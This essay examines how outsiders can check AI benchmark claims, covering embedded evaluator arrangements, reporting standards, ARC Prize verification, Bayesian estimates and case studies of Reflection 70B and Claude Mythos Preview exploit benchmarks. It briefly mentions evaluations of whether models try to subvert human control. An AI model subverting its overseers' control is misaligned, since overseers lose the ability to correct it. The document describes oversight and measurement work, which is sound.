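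Outsiders' ability to check a result differed across three arrangements in 2026. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. From August to October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a six-person team. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

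| | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | OpenAI provided access to the model | Anthropic paid no fee but supplied free tokens | OpenAI supplies Apollo with tools and computation |
| Who chose the test | METR used its own software tasks | METR worked from interviews and internal data | Both sides agree a scope, and METR sets priorities within it |
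| Who could edit | OpenAI had to review and approve the text | Anthropic could redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Who could stop it | OpenAI could block conclusions based on non-public information | Anthropic says that it has no veto | Findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's attestation or separate proof |

The hope of being hired again can sway an evaluator that depends on a client, even if nobody asks for a favour. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic and used the free tokens mostly for data analysis. METR acknowledges on its website that several AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for its research. Free access and tokens are a weaker tie than a fee, but an organisation that studies frontier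 models needs access to them.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a closer relationship with OpenAI. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares the arrangement to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence. Readers should know about both the relationship and the reported refusal. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

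Who chooses the test can matter more than who pays for it. METR ran its own suite of tasks on Sol, and OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent work in general as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. The November agreements are narrower. In the first phase, METR will examine only OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, though it can decide what to look for there. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to subvert human control.

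OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. A finding with a limited scope can still be correct, but the lack of reported problems outside that scope isn't evidence that there are none.

The right to edit has had the most visible effect at Anthropic. In October the company said it could demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. Сизов (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic itself decides what belongs in a category.

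METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore check the conclusion only in part and mostly have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than trusting Anthropic's account of itself but worse than seeing the data.

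A developer's right to stop publication is harder to notice than a redaction. If a developer can block unfavourable evaluations, the published ones are a selected sample, which distorts the picture just as unreported test runs do. In its note on the Sol report, METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff would look only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions as a result of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

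Before METR wrote the public version of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies approved which non-public details it could disclose. Later agreements give companies less control and make interference easier to see. METR may state publicly whether it considers Anthropic's redactions justified. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

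These agreements concern safety, and none requires anyone to verify a benchmark score. But OpenAI says its assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Someone with access to all of these for the invented model A could answer questions that an outside rerun cannot. They could search the training data for the 25 items, count the runs the developer did not report, and confirm which version of the model produced the 84%.

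### What reporting standards ask for

Readers without inside access depend on what the developer chooses to report, and several groups have tried to standardise these reports. NIST's draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, from January 2026, covers the widest range of tests, with voluntary advice on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The statistical guidance NIST published the following month adds the requirement most relevant to small tests, which is to state whether a score describes the items tested or the wider population of similar items.

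STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, covers a smaller field in more detail. Its first version deals with tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it report how they built and marked the test, how they tried to get the best performance out of the model, what baseline they used and how they interpreted the result. The standard includes a three-page template. Most of these points apply equally to a coding test.

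The most demanding proposal comes from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. NeurIPS is one of the leading conferences on machine learning. The proposal would make researchers list every safety claim in a paper, along with the material needed to evaluate it, and would tie the permitted strength of each claim to how much of that material others can see:

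- If the researchers release the prompts, code, marking rules, data and model version, so that others can rerun the test, the claim has full support.
- If release would be dangerous but a confidential panel or approved auditors can examine the material, the claim has strong but qualified support.
- If not even confidential review is possible, the claim may appear only as context, and the researchers can't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

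The proposal doesn't cover plain benchmark scores unless someone uses them to justify a decision of this kind, so the invented announcement would be exempt. Its underlying principle still fits the case well: a developer that shows nobody the 300 items could report its 84% as its own experience, but not as proof that A is seven times better than B. To prevent anyone from calling everything too sensitive to share, reviewers would check whether the requested level of secrecy fits the claim, and the confidential panel could order more openness.

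Vishwarupe and colleagues have reason to think that voluntary reporting isn't enough. They cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 and no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. They also discuss Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presented in April 2026, the month after its draft announcement leaked. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes evaluated the model independently, but parts of the risk assessment were redacted and outsiders could not reproduce the results that mattered most for safety.

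### How ARC Prize checks a submission

Reporting standards describe what a tester should disclose. The ARC Prize Foundation also requires outside teams to provide a system that the foundation can run itself. It introduced its verification programme because self-reported scores used different tasks and prompts, so readers could not compare them.

The ARC Prize Foundation requires a team to publish its full solution, since downloadable weights alone don't count as open source. The team must package the solution as a Kaggle notebook that starts with one click, finishes within 12 hours and costs no more than $10,000 to run. The foundation reads the code to check that it doesn't record the tasks or contact unknown services. It then replaces the public tasks with semi-private ones, runs the notebook and accepts the new score if it differs from the public score by no more than the limits described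 earlier.

The ARC Prize Foundation's check reruns the system and tests it on new tasks. A system with stored answers to the public tasks would fail on the new ones, and so would a system that depended on manual adjustments, because the foundation won't make any. The foundation also publishes replays of its own ARC-AGI-3 tests, which show every move a model made.

The foundation is fairly independent, judged by the same four questions. AI companies donate money and computing credits, but under its policy the donations are public and donors have no say over methods or timing. Board members and staff with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about it. The foundation must publish results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release, and no sponsor can extend that deadline. A panel of academics provides outside oversight. According to the launch announcement,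 the panel's task was to audit the testing process, but the current policy describes a high-level review that does not cover individual results.

Few systems go through this check, because the foundation verifies only submissions it considers exceptional. Most scores on its community leaderboard get only a light review. Closed models can qualify separately, either through a commercial service with revenue above $10 million a month or by arrangement with a company the foundation trusts. An anonymous developer who won't release a model, like the maker of Gestalt, can't qualify either way.

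### Cost, confidentiality and leakage

Cost is the first of three main reasons developers and evaluators don't allow more checks. The foundation didn't retest six models after changing its ARC-AGI-3 prompt because of the cost, and it reimburses outside teams at most $2,500 per verified record. Cost is a serious obstacle to checking small improvements, but it is a poor excuse for not checking an extreme gap, because an outsider could test a random 25 of the 300 items for a small fraction of the cost of the full set.

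Developers have a stronger reason to keep evidence confidential when it concerns training methods, which competitors could copy. Anthropic gave this reason for the redactions in METR's report. A benchmark score needs far less protection, because a developer can release item-level results and counts of refusals and errors without revealing how it trained the model.

Leakage can't be fully prevented, because every outside check shows the items to someone, but a tester can limit it by using only a few items per check. If each check uses up 25 items, a set of 300 lasts for twelve checks, and a commitment made at the start assures later readers that the remaining items are the original ones. Tests that let a model search the web are hard to repeat because the web changes between runs and may come to contain the answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that, for one such evaluation, Anthropic replaced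 the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents that people had checked, so that a later run would search the same pages.

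## How likely an extreme gap is to be real

Most readers see a claim before anyone has checked it, so they have to judge how likely the gap is to be real from what they know about models, tests and the people who report results.

### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic can argue for a low estimate as follows:

1. Leading models usually score close together, so real extreme gaps are rare.
2. Errors and selection can produce large gaps between similar models.
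3. Surprising results spread more readily than ordinary ones.
4. An extreme gap that nobody has verified is therefore probably wrong or exaggerated.

Twyman's law, a rule of thumb in data analysis, rests on similar reasoning: "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong." According to Storytelling with Data's *interesting data is probably wrong*, the law is named after Tony Twyman, a pioneer of audience research for British television and radio. If a programme's measured audience doubles overnight, the cause is more likely to be a counting error than a real increase in viewers.

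The chance that an extreme gap is real depends on how common real extreme gaps are. Suppose testers make 1,000 comparisons between leading models, and in 10 of them one model really is far ahead. If testing mistakes create an equally large gap in 3% of the other 990, there will be about 30 false gaps, and only one extreme gap in four will be real. But if 100 of the 1,000 comparisons involve a real extreme gap, the same rate of mistakes produces 27 false ones, and almost four in five extreme gaps will be real.

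### How close the leading models are

The first premise is correct on broad measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale of general ability. GPT-4 led it for about a year, but The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months, or 8 points on the index, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

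An average over many tests hides much larger gaps on single tests. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) tested whether models could turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks. Of three models in use that spring, GPT-5.4 succeeded 54 times, Claude Opus 4.6 15 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12 times. GPT-5.4's more than fourfold lead over Gemini was real on this test, though a reader who had heard only that ratio might have suspected a mistake.

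The leading models usually score close together on broad indexes and familiar tests, which is a reason to be sceptical of a huge lead on one of these. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a huge lead on a new, specialised test.

### How often errors are large enough

Errors and selection can create an extreme gap, as the invented set of 300 items and the PHYBench grader showed. The sceptic's argument also requires that this happen often, and the evidence on how often it happens depends on the source of the claim.

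Figures published by large companies can change without explanation. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its announcement gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on one test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 78% about three hours later and was 83% the next day. OpenAI told Fortune that it always verifies results before publication and that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal, but this doesn't explain why a rival's score changed twice after publication.

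A swing of 10 points could reverse the ranking of two models with close scores, but it is far too small to produce a gap like the one between A and B. Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA-Diamond scores also suggests that established developers make few very large errors on public tests. It is only weak evidence about private tests, and it provides no evidence about results from anonymous accounts.

### What popularity says about a result

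The evidence that surprising results spread more readily is mostly anecdotal. *Reflections on Reflection*, from the investor's newsletter Air Street Press, describes a familiar cycle in which a developer announces a very high score, nearly everyone is impressed for a few days, nobody can replicate it, and the discussion stops. The investor doesn't count how often this happens or how many impressive scores turn out to be real. The viral "Claude Saga 6" image is another anecdote.

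Even if people share extreme gaps more often than ordinary results, a shared extreme gap is no less likely to be real, unless false gaps attract more attention than real ones. Suppose 100 comparisons include two mistaken extreme gaps, and people share an extreme gap 20 times as often as an ordinary result. Mistaken gaps then make up 29% of shared results (40 of every 138) instead of 2%. But people would also share real extreme gaps 20 times as often, so the proportion of extreme gaps that are real would stay the same.

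False results may well spread further than true ones, because someone who invents a score can make it as astonishing as they like, while an honest tester has to report what the models did. A correction may also reach fewer people than the original claim. A result's popularity is therefore weak evidence against the gap being real.

### How a small difference in ability becomes a huge gap

The best reply to the sceptic is that two models can be close in ability and still get very different scores. As with the 40-step tasks described earlier, one mistake can ruin a long task. If a model gets each of n independent steps right with probability q, its chance of finishing is:

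q^n

On tasks with 50 steps, a model that is 99% reliable per step finishes about 61%, while one that is 90% reliable finishes about 0.5%. The first model scores more than 100 times as high as the second, even though they would be only 9 points apart on a test of single steps.

| Reliability per step | Tasks of 1 step | Tasks of 10 steps | Tasks of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
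| 99% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Going from 90% to 99% per-step reliability is arguably more than a modest improvement, since it removes nine mistakes out of ten, but smaller differences also matter. A model with 97% reliability finishes 22% of the 50-step tasks, so raising its reliability by 2 points, to 99%, almost triples its score.

Each row of the table has a tenth as many mistakes as the row above. On 50-step tasks, the first such improvement adds 60 points, the second 35 and the third only 4. Large gaps therefore appear on tasks hard enough that the weaker model nearly always fails, but not so hard that the stronger one does too. New, hard tests are often in this range because their designers look for tasks that existing models can't do. The weaker model's score is then close to zero, which also makes the ratio between the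 two scores very large. ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, rose from below 1% to almost 100% within months, partly because the harness changed.

Epoch AI finds a similar pattern when it fits S-shaped curves that relate general ability to the score on each benchmark. Where a curve is steep, a small increase in ability raises the score a lot, and the benchmark will probably soon be too easy to separate the best models. An extreme gap on such a benchmark can be real and still disappear within a few months.

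The multi-step calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to repair. Real tasks break all three assumptions. If a model gets every step right on 90% of tasks and every step wrong on the other 10%, its average reliability is 90% per step, but it finishes 90% of the tasks instead of the 0.5% that the calculation gives. If its mistakes are independent but it notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, it performs like a model with 99% reliability and finishes 61%. The calculation shows how a gap can arise, but a per-step figure alone isn't enough to predict a score.

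The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a milder version of the effect when it tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network in April 2026. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it.

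If every step were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, models that averaged 22 and 16 steps would have about a 97.6% and a 95.3% chance of passing each step, and would finish about 46% and 22% of their attempts. Both finished fewer, perhaps because some late steps are harder than the rest. The split of three against none is also less decisive than it sounds, because two equally good models would produce one that uneven about one time in five.

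### Weighing the invented example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change an estimate. For the invented announcement, let "real" mean that A would also lead B by at least 30 points on new items of the same kind, under matching conditions. Suppose that before hearing of the announcement, a reader gives such a gap a probability of 20%. Suppose also that a report like this would appear with probability 0.5 if the gap is real and 0.1 if it is not, whether through error, selection or invention. Then:

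P(real | report) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 56%

After the report, the gap is slightly more likely than not to be real. The odds, which are the probability that it is real divided by the probability that it is not, are 0.10 to 0.08, or 1.25. Suppose an outsider then reruns the test and finds the gap again, and that this result is ten times as likely if the gap is real as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 12.5, which is a probability of about 93%.

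A reader who starts with a 5% probability that the gap is real, instead of 20%, reaches about 21% after the report and 72% after a rerun that also finds the gap. The table below includes the case of a failed rerun. It assumes that a rerun finds the gap 90% of the time if the gap is real and 9% of the time if it is not.

| Starting estimate | After the report | If a rerun finds the gap | If a rerun doesn't find it |
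|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 93% | 12% |
| 5% | 21% | 72% | 3% |

These inputs are assumptions that nobody has measured for claims of this kind, but the calculation is still useful because it shows which of them matter. The report raises the reader's estimate only because of the assumption that it is five times as likely to appear if the gap is real. An anonymous screenshot may be just as likely to appear whether or not the gap is real, in which case it shouldn't change the estimate. The ratio should be above five for a claim from a developer that will release the model next month and would be embarrassed if the claim were false.

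The factor of ten for the rerun also needs justification. It should be lower if the rerun uses the same 25 items and the developer may have picked them by hand. A factor of two would raise the estimate from 56% to only 71%.

### Reflection 70B

The sceptic's prediction came true in September 2024. Matt Shumer, chief executive of the small writing-software company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, supposedly Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B with further training. According to Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, Shumer called it the world's top open-source model and said that it beat GPT-4o on every benchmark tested and "clobbers" Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B. He claimed a surprising ranking, not a several-fold lead, but believing him still meant accepting that a small company had overtaken some of the largest developers.

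Reflection 70B was available to download, so the check took only two days. VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* reports that Artificial Analysis tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The model scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and significantly below Llama 3.1 70B, which it was supposed to improve on.

Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong. According to The Decoder (2024), his explanation was that the public files were a mixture of several models and that the version on the company's own servers did better. This was possible, and faulty hosting often lowers scores. Shumer then tested the explanation by giving selected testers private access, but according to Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false*, Artificial Analysis still couldn't reach the announced scores.

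Private access also made it hard to know which model was answering. Some users thought the private service was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data and ran the service, denied this but accepted that some of the strange behaviour was reproducible. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* says that Chaudhary's later investigation found a bug in the benchmarking code and did not reproduce all of the original scores.

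Five days after the launch, Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself. In October, The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) quoted him as admitting that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported". Critics alleged fraud. The bug is a more innocent explanation for at least some of the error, and the public evidence doesn't settle how much of it was deliberate.

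### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview was harder to check and turned out to be largely right. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 7 April 2026) reported how often two models turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, about 90 times as often.

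Hardly anyone could repeat this, because Anthropic gave access to only about 40 organisations. It kept most of its other findings secret because more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this secrecy made some claims difficult to verify. They published cryptographic commitments to several reports and exploits, and promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers about the flaw.

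The company's own technical report shows that the 90-fold figure needs careful reading. The test consisted of 250 attempts, five from each of 50 groups of crashes. Anthropic found that almost every success used the same two bugs, whichever crashes the model had started from. The 181 successes were therefore far from 181 independent achievements. Anthropic ran the test again without those bugs, and *Firefox 147*, a summary of the charts, gives the results:

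| | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full exploits, all bugs | 72.4% | 0.8% |
| Full exploits, two bugs removed | 4.4% | about 0% |
| Full or partial success, two bugs removed | 85.2% | 7.6% |

Overall, Mythos Preview could fully exploit four different bugs and Opus 4.6 could exploit one. The lead looks much smaller at four against one than at 181 against 2, though both counts are accurate. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a protective barrier that a real attacker would have to get past.

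Evidence from outside Anthropic, including AISI's network attack, soon supported a large lead for Mythos Preview over earlier models. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced 15. Academics designed the benchmark and set the method, but Anthropic ran both models, so this was not a fully independent rerun. Those counts include only attacks through the intended flaw. Counting every attack that captured the secret file gives 226 and 36, which reduces the lead from about tenfold to sixfold.

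ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, contains 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases. No other model did so with the same harness, though one did twice with its own private harness. Anthropic ran the Claude models here too, but the benchmark's designers received all the transcripts and verified the results.

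The lead over competitors was smaller and less stable. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. Less than a month later, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished AISI's network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 produced 120 exploits, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI's newest model was 1.3-fold, compared with tenfold over its own previous model.

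Part of the confusion came from two versions of Mythos Preview sharing a name. AISI first tested an early version, then tested a newer one in May. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer version also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the newer version and GPT-5.5 were equally good at the first attack, a gap as large as 6 to 3 would still arise by chance more than a third of the time, so that attack alone can't establish a lead over GPT-5.5.

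Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks in June. It estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in developing exploits (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, and that earlier comparisons had missed the difference because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests. The two intervals overlap, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

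The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's other claim, that there was a leap in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computation. Mozilla fixed an unusually large number of bugs, but its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits "other AI models" as well as Mythos Preview. In the heavily checked software curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had.

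Anthropic noticed exaggeration among its own employees too. In the first weeks of use, some said the model had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than they had first thought, or different. In some cases, the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic adds that it followed up only on positive claims, which biases the comparison.

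The claims about Reflection 70B were easy to check and turned out to be false. Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview were hard to check, but the model was mostly as strong as the company had said. Two cases are too few to show how often such claims are true, though they do show that restricted access is weak evidence of deception, provided that outsiders such as AISI can test the model. In both cases, the benchmark results became more informative once someone tested the right version against a strong baseline.

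### From a score to an ability

Even when a model did achieve a reported score, readers can draw the wrong conclusion from it. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, which led some experts to expect too much. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. A few weeks later, o3-mini scored 32% in OpenAI's own test, yet according to the same post, it apparently couldn't solve a single recent Olympiad problem.

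The writer, a former Olympiad silver medallist, suspects that the type of question explains most of this. FrontierMath problems have a number or another short answer that a program can mark. Such problems often reward familiar ideas and accurate calculation, while Olympiad problems require proofs and usually more original ideas. One problem from a Hungarian school competition asks whether a grasshopper can land on every positive whole number exactly once, using jumps of every whole-number length. Five pupils in the eighth and ninth grades solved it, but the model got it wrong every time the writer tried it.

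Glazer's reply weakens the argument somewhat. The high scores came from much longer reasoning than the public could buy, and the records of o3-mini's successful run showed that it caught many of its own errors. The writer had therefore tested a weaker set-up than OpenAI had, and accepted the correction. But the main difficulty remained, because people who couldn't see the problems had no way to tell what 32% meant. A contributor to FrontierMath added that the problems vary greatly in the skills they require and in how easy their answers are to guess.

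The 2025 Olympiad results support the warning about o3, since only unreleased models reached the gold-medal score. The FrontierMath result was a fair sign of rapid progress but a poor guide to what o3 itself could do. The writer also accepts that the scores can help rank models, even if they don't measure how good each one is at mathematics.

Converting a score to another scale adds further assumptions. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* used the estimated length of the tasks to convert this 13-point gap into time horizons of 34 hours and 6 hours, a nearly sixfold lead. The commenter warned that the method is unreliable because nobody knows what score a perfect model could get.

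The warning is more serious because OpenAI's audit judged 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks faulty. Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% means it passed about 470 tasks, including at least 50 of those 82. Without knowing how it passed them, a reader can't tell how much of the 13-point gap reflects better programming.

The same caution applies to the invented example. Suppose a reader is 93% sure, after the rerun, that A is far ahead on items of this kind, and thinks such a lead has a 50% chance of carrying over to their own work. The chance that A is far ahead at that work is then about 46%. Another rerun on the same kind of items could raise that figure to 50% at most, but trying both models on a few dozen of the reader's own tasks would test the conclusion directly.
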